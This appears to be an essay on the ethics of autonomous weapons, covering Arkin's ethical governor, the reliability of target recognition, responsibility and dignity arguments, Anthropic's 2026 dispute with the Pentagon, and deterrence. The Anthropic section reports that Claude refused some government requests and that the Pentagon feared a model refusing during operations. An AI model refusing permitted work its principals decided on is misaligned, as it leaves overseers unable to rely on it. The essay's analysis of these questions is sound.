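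The Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and she credited their leaders. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) includes her remarks but also reports that 10% said they had mistreated people or property, so she can be only partly right.

The survey supports Arkin less than it first appears to. It counted stealing, hitting, kicking and needless damage to property as mistreatment, some of which a drone can't do. To compare soldiers with autonomous weapons, Arkin would need to know how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which the survey did not cover.

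### The ethical governor

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of a program that would hold a robot to the law. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine's speed within limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and works as follows:

1. The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission instructions into simple statements, such as "the target has been identified" or "the target is near a hospital".
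3. It retrieves the rules. A long-term store holds the law of war, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. A short-term store holds the orders for this mission.
4. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
5. It checks the obligations. Unless the orders require an attack on this kind of target, the governor blocks it.
6. It searches the available weapons and aiming points for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It then consults a table of how much harm is acceptable for targets of each priority, from one to five.
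7. It permits the attack or blocks it. If it blocks the attack, it reports the reason so that the robot or its commander can plan something else.

In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because the prohibitions protect cultural property, including the cemetery. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor finds an aiming point that spares both buildings but would probably kill anyone in the taxi. The table allows limited civilian harm for this target, so the attack goes ahead.

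These constraints would prevent some crimes, such as a pilot using the software to bomb the hospital in revenge. But Arkin's team assumed that the robot could accurately identify its targets and estimate its own certainty. If the drone mistakes mourners in an open field for soldiers, no prohibition applies and the governor permits the attack. Arkin includes the need for better ways to tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

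His later work concentrates on testing. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a scoring method developed with Pentagon research money. They would simulate many variants of a mission, including the one with the convoy, and score how the weapon behaves. A score of zero means the proposed use is illegal, one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean it exceeds that minimum. Commanders could then approve a weapon for some missions but not others. This is sensible, but a simulation only tests for the kinds of confusion its designers thought of.

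### Telling fighters from civilians

Suppose a drone searches an area with 1,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters, and its software correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. On average, it identifies 47.5 of the 50 fighters. It also mistakes 5% of the 950 civilians for fighters, which is another 47.5 people. Half of the people it identifies as fighters are therefore civilians, although the software is right 95% of the time.

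The share of civilians among the people marked depends on who is in the area. If the same software searches a front line with 950 fighters and 50 civilians, it marks about 902 fighters and two or three civilians. The software is 95% accurate in both places, and a manufacturer could honestly advertise it that way.

The software would have to correctly classify 99.7% of civilians while still finding 95% of the fighters to keep civilians to 5% of the people it marks in the first area.

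The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, so it does not prove that machines are worse. A soldier who was right 95% of the time would also pick out as many civilians as fighters. But soldiers can question people, search them or ask the neighbours, while a drone overhead can do little more than watch.

Arkin's robot could wait and take a second look. If its mistakes the second time were independent of the first, about 45 fighters and two civilians would be marked both times, and civilians would make up only 5% of the total. But a second look can repeat the first mistake, because a farmer carrying a pipe that looks like a rifle will still be carrying it a minute later. Different evidence, such as seeing him fire, would help far more than another look at the pipe.

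### Surrender and wounds

The governor does have a rule for people who are hors de combat. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, it reclassifies him as a noncombatant and sends a request for friendly forces to take him prisoner.

The machine first has to recognise that someone has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Raised hands are fairly easy to see, but a badly wounded man may lie as still as a sniper, and somebody hiding in a ditch may try to surrender by throwing out his rifle. Arkin's point about fear is strongest here, because a soldier who suspects a trick may shoot to protect himself, whereas a robot can hold its fire at the risk of being tricked.

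If a drone were programmed not to fire on anyone with raised hands, enemy fighters would soon learn that they could raise their hands whenever it appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. Soldiers would disarm them and lead them away, which a drone can't do. The drone's owners would then be tempted to loosen the rule, which would endanger people who really were surrendering.

### Weighing proportionality

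Whether someone is a fighter is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to find. But proportionality requires comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit. Arkin's governor avoids this problem by using a table of values that his team made up for the demonstration.

Someone also has to set the target's priority. The convoy might rate a two on a quiet day and a five if it is carrying ammunition to a battle that will end tonight. Most of the legal judgment is made in choosing that number. The governor then applies the number even if the battle has since ended.

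Armies already use numbers in a similar way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models make targeting decisions, borrows an American military threshold for acceptable civilian harm, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, writes in a separate post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the rules of engagement soldiers memorise are an algorithm. In an artillery attack, one person requests fire, others check the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crews shoot, without anyone deliberating about the whole attack.

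He is right about routine attacks. But an observer who sees a wedding party come round the corner can call off the attack even if nobody wrote a rule about weddings, while the governor can stop an attack only for a reason that somebody entered in advance.

### Why a missile is easier

Intercepting a missile involves very few of these judgments, because nobody has to decide whether it is surrendering or taking part in hostilities. *Warfare* explains that Iron Dome identifies objects by radar and then assesses features such as their direction and speed. Physics can be used to calculate where an object will land. The defender still has to consider falling debris, but usually little else.

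The base rate also helps when most of the approaching objects are attack drones. Suppose 99 attack drones and one light aircraft approach a power station, and the software is again right 95% of the time. It correctly marks about 94 of the drones, and mistakes the aircraft for a drone in one such raid out of 20. Shooting down the aircraft would be a terrible accident, but the share of targets marked wrongly would be far lower than on a target list where half the people are civilians.

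In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that Arkin's case is stronger than critics allow if armies confine the weapons to narrowly restricted settings. He still supports a ban, for moral reasons that would apply even to accurate machines.

### Whether the number of attacks would stay the same

Arkin compares a robot with a soldier in the same situation. Russell replies in *What if*, an article for the World Economic Forum, that the situations would differ. Supporters assume that autonomous weapons would attack in the same places, as often and against the same people as soldiers do now. Russell likens this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears.

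Suppose soldiers make 100 attacks and kill one civilian in 10% of them, so 10 civilians die. Robots cut that rate to 5%, but the army makes 400 attacks because robots are cheap and risk no soldiers' lives, so 20 civilians die. Civilian deaths have doubled even though each robot obeys the law better than a soldier would.

The American war against Iran in 2026 is some evidence that faster targeting leads to more attacks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the United States had never carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and AI seems to have made it possible. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports that the US Air Force hopes eventually to hit 1,000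 targets an hour.

On 28 February, bombs hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The Decoder blames outdated target databases and a missed note identifying the building as a school. The weapons were not autonomous, and outdated records can mislead people as well as software. But staff are less likely to find such a note when they have to review thousands of targets in a few days.

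Arkin's supporters can answer that more attacks aren't necessarily worse if they are lawful and end the war sooner. Russell's argument shows that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, but it doesn't show that deaths would rise. Bogosian tried to estimate the effect on total casualties and concluded that they could rise or fall, depending on how much more governments mind losing soldiers than machines.

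Russell's objection also has little force against interceptors, because a defender can't shoot down more missiles than the enemy launches.

Another of his points is harder to answer. Supporters of ethical robots think that even well-trained soldiers follow the rules so badly that machines could do better. They therefore can't assume that dictators and terrorists would follow the rules when using the machines, since a ruler who wanted a massacre would leave out the governor.

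Governments that have military lawyers may also lose interest in safeguards. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%. If leaders see protecting civilians as an obstacle, they are unlikely to pay for robots that do it better.

### How well software recognises targets

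Arkin's governor blocks an attack unless the robot's confidence in its target identification is high enough. This works only if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles that did well in perfect conditions. After a small change, it was right only about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%, so a governor that required 80% confidence would not have stopped its mistakes.

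Engineers call this kind of change "distribution shift", meaning that the data a system encounters in use differ from the data it learned from. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that good benchmark scores don't guarantee reliable performance after deployment, and suggests monitoring for these shifts. A weapon with such a monitor could hold fire when its surroundings became unfamiliar, if the monitor detected the change quickly enough.

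In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), for example, a standard drone detector made no confident correct detections once the fog was thick enough. A version trained on foggy images still made them at every level tested. False detections increased for both, but the main effect was missed drones. For an air defence battery, such misses endanger the power station more than they endanger passers-by.

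Predicting what a drone is about to do is harder than spotting it. When several conditions changed at once, the classifiers in *DroneShield-AI* (2026) were right 60% to 62% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. All the flights were simulated, so results in a real war could be worse.

A lack of data is a particular problem for armies, since few collections of military images are public. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) therefore tests civilian detectors and data on new images of military vehicles, some of which appear tiny or are partly hidden.

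The enemy will also try to fool the software. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) shows that a specially designed patch can deceive vehicle detectors that use both ordinary and infrared cameras, even though combining the two ought to make deception harder. The patch worked 78.4% of the time against an undefended detector and 52.1% of the time against the best of three defences. Patches designed for one detector often worked on others.

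Better training helps detectors resist attacks. When researchers attacked the detector in *ARMOR* (2026) with patches in drone footage of a crowded car park, its confidence stayed well above the usual threshold. Soldiers also fall for decoys, but they are less likely than identical drones to all make the same mistake.

A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". The published tests are fairly consistent with this. They mostly involve vehicles and drones, so they are weak evidence on whether software can tell a fighter from a civilian. That task is harder, and it is the one Arkin's argument depends on most.

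### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic also cited reliability in 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. In July 2025 it was one of four American AI companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. During later negotiations it asked for two exceptions, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The first was the mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated fundamental rights. The second was fully autonomous weapons, because it did not believe that "today's frontier AI models are reliable enough" and thought using them would endanger both American troops and civilians.

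More reliable models could remove the reason for the second exception, so it is not a refusal in principle. The evidence on target recognition supports Anthropic's caution only indirectly, because those tests used specialised image detectors, not large language models like Claude.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it feared the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and people would die as a result. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic described, so either the terms went further than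 Anthropic said or Michael was describing them loosely.

The Pentagon's fear is a problem for Arkin's proposal because his governor is designed to block attacks it classifies as unlawful. An army that insists on deciding for itself what is lawful may not want a weapon that can override its decisions, especially if the weapon might be wrong.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, American forces reportedly still used Claude in their operations in Iran through Maven, a Palantir system.

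#### What other laboratories agreed to

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the same day, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. OpenAI's head of national security said the deal keeps its models in the cloud, so nobody can build them directly into weapons or sensors. The head of its robotics team resigned in protest within days.

The limit would keep OpenAI's models out of a drone that has to work without a radio link, but it would not by itself rule out every autonomous weapon. A model in a distant data centre could still select targets and send them to a launcher, and under the Geneva definition the two would count as one weapon system.

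Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI also reached a deal to use its Grok model in classified systems. By May the Pentagon had agreements for such systems with xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not with Anthropic.

#### The court rulings

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both labels. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the labels. She found that it violated the First Amendment because the government had wanted to make a public example of the company.

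In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority held that this second law does not require malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that it was enough that Anthropic could influence how the model behaved and that Claude had refused some government requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

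Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to decline, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

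Two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court decides, the label stands, and the Pentagon can order contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it. Michael said that the Pentagon itself no longer used Claude for "war activities".

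## Responsibility and dignity when a machine selects the person killed

More reliable models would address Anthropic's stated worry about autonomous weapons, but some philosophers and lawyers would object even to a weapon that identified every target correctly. One objection is that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it caused. Another is that letting a machine select people to kill denies their worth, or that the machine kills them without acting for any reason.

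### Who answers for the deaths

The best-known version of the objection about responsibility comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. It has four premises:

1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold somebody responsible for each death.
2. It would be unfair to hold an autonomous weapon's programmers responsible for whom it kills.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commander who sent it responsible.
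4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.

If all four are true, using the weapon is wrong. Sparrow's example is a drone that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The drone identified them correctly, but its software may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A pilot who did this could stand trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a drone does it.

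Sparrow's drone is much more independent than any weapon now in service. It learns from experience and acts on something like beliefs and desires, which the usual definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are comparable to artillery. An officer who fires a shell knows that it may land in the wrong place, and he is responsible if it does. By this reasoning, Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to the Phalanx gun, and probably not to today's interceptor drones either.

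### Programmers, commanders and machines

Sparrow gives the programmers two defences. First, they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army takes on the risk by using it. Second, a machine that learns will eventually do things its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

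The warning only moves responsibility from the programmers to the army. The comparison with parents is doubtful, because parents don't sell their children to armies as weapons. A company that knows a drone may revise its own rules for choosing targets, and sells it anyway, can be held responsible for that decision.

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) compares weapons to bridges instead. A public authority decides how strong a bridge must be, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. Governments could likewise set a standard for how reliably a weapon must spare civilians, and approve each weapon only for certain conditions. If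 a commander then sent a drone approved for the open sea into a town, the commander would clearly be to blame.

Bogosian writes in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that when soldiers kill innocent people by mistake, armies already often blame a commander for inadequate procedures.

Commanders are the more difficult case. Sparrow argues that a commander's orders influence what an autonomous machine does but don't determine it, so she could face punishment for something she did not control. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but don't understand them well enough to deserve punishment.

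Simpson and Müller think this comparison counts against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them, and Kony is plainly responsible for the people they killed. Simpson and Müller contrast this with the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler killed by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. Perhaps nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them to fight, as Kony did with the children he abducted and as an army does with a nearly autonomous weapon.

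Their reply is convincing about reckless commanders, but less so about a careful one whose well-tested weapon does something dreadful. Himmelreich (2019) discusses such a commander in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. He agrees that responsibility requires control, and says a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave the order and would not happen if she didn't.

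Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another or none. But she controls whether the drone puts anyone in the region at risk, because she decides whether to send it.

Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but he is obviously responsible. Since the commander, unlike the killer, may have good intentions, Himmelreich adds a second comparison, to the leader of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The rescue fails, and the climber and a ranger die. Even if the decision was right, the leader has to explain it and may owe the families an apology. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, which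 is different from being blameworthy.

Holding a commander answerable gives Sparrow much of what he asks for, because he thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted. The commander could tell the relatives that she sent a drone that attacks the wrong people about once in 500 attacks, and that she accepted the risk to hold a river crossing. The relatives of someone killed by a stray shell can't expect a better answer.

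However, she can give that answer only if she knows the risk. If nobody has tested the drone in conditions like those in the valley where she used it, the figure of one in 500 means very little. Himmelreich expects armies to test their weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction, but Human Rights Watch reports that the Geneva text of September 2026 leaves out predictability and reliability. Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, argues that unpredictability need not rule out a self-learning weapon under some restricted conditions. That seems right for an empty stretch of sea, where an unexpected choice of target is unlikely to hurt a bystander.

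The premise that the machine cannot be held responsible is the safest of the four. Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer in a way that would entitle it to compensation if it turned out to be innocent. If a machine could suffer like that, sending it to war in a soldier's place would be morally no better, because its destruction would matter as much as the soldier's death. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes that such robots could not be punished, but this makes no difference to present weapons. The threat of destruction would hardly deter a loitering drone, which destroys itself when it hits its target.

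Michael Robillard, another philosopher, thinks the whole argument rests on a confusion. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he denies that a weapon could make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If it only carries out what people decided earlier, he argues, those people are responsible. In a 2017 blog post, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, he concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Deciding doesn't always bring full responsibility, since children make decisions for which they aren't fully responsible. But he is right about today's drones, whose software doesn't come close to a child's understanding.

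### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller also reject the premise that somebody must be to blame for every death. If the heaviest rain in 300 years washes away a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame for the people who drown, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. They would tolerate some blameless deaths from autonomous weapons too, perhaps one civilian for every 100 combatants. They would do so only if the weapons put the enemy country's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows.

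One complaint is that this arrangement protects an army's soldiers while foreign civilians bear the risk. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies for a population of 20 million, in which each person starts with a one in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Expected deaths | Who is worse off than before |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | Nobody |
| Halve everyone's risk | 20 | Nobody |
| Nearly eliminate the risk for 19 million people, but raise it to one in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | One million people |
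| Eliminate the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest | 10 | Nobody |

The third policy causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it is objectionable because it sacrifices a million people for everybody else's benefit. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the last policy. The army's soldiers would no longer be in danger, and enemy civilians would be safer than before, though not as safe as the soldiers.

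This is a good answer if civilians are safer overall. They may not be if armies with more accurate weapons attack much more often, as Russell warns.

Sparrow objects to weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible, so he doesn't demand a culprit for every accident either. The disagreement is therefore about how often a death would be nobody's fault. Such deaths should be rare if the weapon has been properly tested and approved. If it hasn't, most deaths would be the fault of whoever skipped the testing.

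### Crime and compensation

Moral blame is separate from criminal guilt, which usually requires a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. A machine has none, as *Warfare* points out. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. But the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one.

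Prosecutors would have to charge the commander for her own decision to use the drone. If she knew it would bomb surrendering soldiers, the case would be straightforward, because the drone was merely her weapon. If she was careless, she would probably escape conviction at the International Criminal Court, whose statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard lawyer who works with Human Rights Watch, says in the International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons* that holding an operator responsible could be "legally challenging and arguably unfair".

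So there is a gap in criminal law, but it already exists for ordinary weapons. A gunner who carelessly shells the wrong village may escape conviction for the same reason. Governments could narrow the gap by making it a crime to use an autonomous weapon outside the conditions they approved.

State responsibility has no such gap, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died when the Vincennes shot down their airliner. It did not admit legal liability, and no court had convicted anyone. A state could pay in the same way for deaths caused by a swarm. The CCW's expert group agreed in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as quoted in the International Bar Association article.

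Getting a state to pay is much harder. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* that "you don't really have liability in war". The American military could sue the supplier of a faulty weapon, but a civilian wrongly attacked by that weapon has little chance of doing so. The same article contrasts this with self-driving cars, where some manufacturers, including Volvo, intend to accept liability for accidents regardless of fault. States could accept the same rule for autonomous weapons and pay for every civilian death, which would give them a financial reason to make the weapons safer and spare families from having to prove that anyone had been careless.

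### Death by algorithm

A family might know who was responsible, receive compensation and still object to how their relative died. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that letting machines choose whom to kill reduces people to objects, because the victim becomes data for software to process. In 2013 he called on governments to suspend work on such weapons. Asaro had argued a year earlier that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the particular case and judged that lethal force is justified. A death sentence passed by a computer would be arbitrary in this sense, even if the prisoner was guilty.

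Sparrow made a similar point in 2007, writing that an army which takes no responsibility for killing its enemies treats them "like vermin". He drew on Thomas Nagel, who had argued in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at them as a subject. Sparrow later made respect central to his case in *Robots and respect*.

The usual reply is that killing with bombs and shells shows no respect either. A gun crew firing at a map reference never sees the people it kills. Bogosian adds that infantry often fire at a position to make the enemy take cover, without aiming at anyone or thinking about each death. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves's response to Sparrow, also called *Robots and respect*, argues that the contrast with accepted weapons is illusory. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus likewise finds that some standard ethical arguments fail to distinguish autonomous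 weapons from established ones.

These critics are right that a shell doesn't deliberate, but somebody decided to shell that trench that morning. If a drone searches a valley for human shapes, nobody has decided to attack any of the people in it. A landmine is a closer comparison. Sparrow objects to mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), he notes that an army can lay mines around a base and fence them off from civilians, so danger to civilians can't make a weapon evil in itself. The ban on anti-personnel mines gives his objection limited support, because states adopted it mainly to protect civilians rather than out of respect for soldiers.

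Simpson and Müller expect the horror of dying at a machine's hands to fade. Shoppers disliked self-service checkouts at first and then got used to them, and few people now think artillery is disrespectful. Simpson and Müller also point out that convention partly determines what counts as an insult. But people can get used to degrading treatment, so the horror could fade even if being killed by a machine is degrading.

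The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that people under attack have good reason to care how likely they are to die, and much less reason to care whether a pilot or a program released the bomb. Given a choice between a 4% chance of death from artillery and a 1% chance from drones, a villager would presumably choose the drones, even if she found them horrible.

Her choice doesn't prove that the drones respect her. Someone may beg on his knees to avoid execution and still find the begging humiliating. But it would be hard to justify making her accept four times the risk for the sake of her own dignity. Birnbacher's reply is much weaker for soldiers. A more accurate weapon is more likely to kill its targets, so an infantryman might reasonably prefer the artillery.

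### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* summarises a different objection, made by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser. They argue that machines could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death, even if machines could make moral decisions as well as people do. Purves and his colleagues compare such machines to a soldier who obeys every rule of war but enlisted because he hates the enemy's race, and to a sociopath who feels nothing about killing. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, even if he killed the same people a decent soldier would.

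They treat this as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other considerations could outweigh. If the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, using them might still be right.

*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons. A weapon that can't act for a bad reason may be preferable to troops who will probably act for a good one. The racist soldier is disturbing because of his hatred, which a drone doesn't have.

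The commander's reasons also count. If she sends a swarm to stop an invasion, the swarm needs no motive of its own, any more than her rifle does. Purves and his colleagues could answer that her reasons explain the mission but not the choice of this particular man. That would be fair, but it is essentially Asaro's complaint that nobody considered the man's case. The machine's lack of motives adds little.

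Soldiers can also decline to kill when the law would allow it. Leveringhaus examines the argument that autonomous weapons replace human agency with an artificial kind. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because a man in that state no longer looked like a fascist, only like a fellow human being. A drone programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have attacked him. Removing people from the decision removes the freedom that lets some soldiers show mercy and others be cruel. Nobody knows how often soldiers show mercy as Orwell did.

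### Drones, a crewed vehicle and infantry

A defensive swarm might face attack drones with nobody on board, a crewed armoured vehicle, or infantry advancing on foot. The objections apply very differently to these targets.

| Objection | Unmanned drones | Crewed vehicle | Advancing infantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers for a death | Only if there is an accident | Yes, but the gap is small if the swarm recognises vehicles reliably | Yes |
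| The attack denies a person's worth | No | Disputed, since the software selects a vehicle but people die | Yes |
| The weapon doesn't act for the right reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
| The weapon can't show mercy | No | Yes, while the crew are inside | Yes |

Almost all of the objections about responsibility and dignity don't apply when the targets are drones, because a drone has no human worth to deny and there is no person in it whom a soldier might have spared. An accident could still kill someone, but no machine would have selected that person to be killed, and engineers and governments could treat the danger as they treat the risk of a bridge collapsing.

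The crew of an armoured vehicle are an intermediate case. Simpson and Müller think future weapons could reliably recognise armoured vehicles and artillery pieces by their heat and shape. A target profile for a tank doesn't represent a human being, so Heyns's objection is weaker here. Still, the crew's deaths are not accidental, because whoever launched the swarm knew that tanks have people in them. The more important difference is that soldiers who climb out and run no longer match the profile, so a swarm that attacks only vehicles should not attack them, provided they get far enough from the tank.

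Every objection applies when the targets are advancing infantry, unless their attack removes it. On Jeff McMahan's account, soldiers taking part in an unjust invasion are liable to attack, so they can't complain that the defenders kill them. They might still complain about the method, since even a guilty attacker keeps a right not to be tortured.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, explain what that complaint might be. They suggest that soldiers on both sides have an implicit contract in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life. An army that leaves the killing to machines breaks the contract, even if its targets are attacking. This would explain why many people feel it is worse for a soldier to be killed by a machine than by a person. But conscripts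 rarely agree to anything, and soldiers who storm a trench presumably expect mines, which also kill without a human choosing the victim.

The objections are therefore weaker when the people killed are attackers, but they still apply. The defenders can say that the infantry brought the danger on themselves and could end it by stopping. That is a fair answer only if the swarm recognises and spares men who have thrown down their rifles or turned back.

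An officer could meet most of these objections by choosing the target herself. When infantry approach on foot, she usually has time to watch them, judge that they are attacking and release the swarm against that group. She would then be responsible for the attack and have a reason for it, and she could recall the swarm if the soldiers raised their hands. If she instead left the swarm to attack anyone who crossed the field while she slept, the objections would apply in full, even if everyone who crossed that night was an enemy soldier.

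## Whether defensive swarms make war less likely

Supporters of defensive swarms hope that a swarm able to stop an invasion could also prevent one, because a government is unlikely to order an invasion it expects to fail. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Nuclear deterrence relies instead on the threat of terrible punishment after an attack.

Denial works only if the swarm can stop the invasion and the enemy knows it can. The swarm must also be of little use for invading anyone, or the neighbours will arm themselves against it.

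Convincing an enemy that a defense will work is harder with a swarm than with a fortress, which anyone can photograph. A swarm depends largely on its software, and an owner who demonstrates how well it works also shows the enemy what to jam or imitate. Claims without a demonstration are unlikely to convince generals, who have heard many of them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of "a great deal of hype" about what military AI will do for deterrence.

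Even a proven defence may not deter every kind of attack. Ukraine shoots down most of Russia's drones, but Russia keeps launching them because it loses only some drones when a raid fails. An attacker can lose an army in a failed invasion, so a strong defence should deter invasions better than raids.

But a swarm that attacks only drones can't stop an invasion. For that, a swarm has to destroy vehicles, ships or troops, as American plans for the Taiwan Strait envisage. The better it can do that, the more its owner's neighbours have to fear, because the owner could also send it across the border.

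### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies, whatever the British intended. Two countries that both want peace can therefore frighten each other into an arms race, and perhaps into a war.

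According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether defending is easier than attacking. If $50 million of interceptors cancels out $100 million of attack drones, a country can restore its safety by spending half what its neighbour spent on attack drones. Each reaction is smaller than the purchase that provoked it, so the arms race dies down.

The dilemma also depends on whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and it almost disappears if they can. Peaceful states can then recognise one another by what they buy, and they get some warning of an attack because an aggressor has to build offensive weapons first. They can also agree to ban those weapons.

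Diplomats argued between the world wars about whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon's type depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that many weapons clearly belong to one type or the other, even if some are hard to classify. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. His best test is mobility, because a fort or a fixed gun can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy the enemy's land.

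He also points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive because they have to wait for aircraft to come to them. Interceptor drones on trucks could protect an invading column in the same way. Requiring a defensive weapon to attack only other weapons, which is one of the five tests, is a good way to protect people but does much less to reassure a neighbouring country.

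### What a rival can observe

Analysts can use satellite images to count a swarm's launchers and measure how far they are from the border, but inspectors can't determine what the software will treat as a target in the future. A ban based on a drone's weight has the same limitation.

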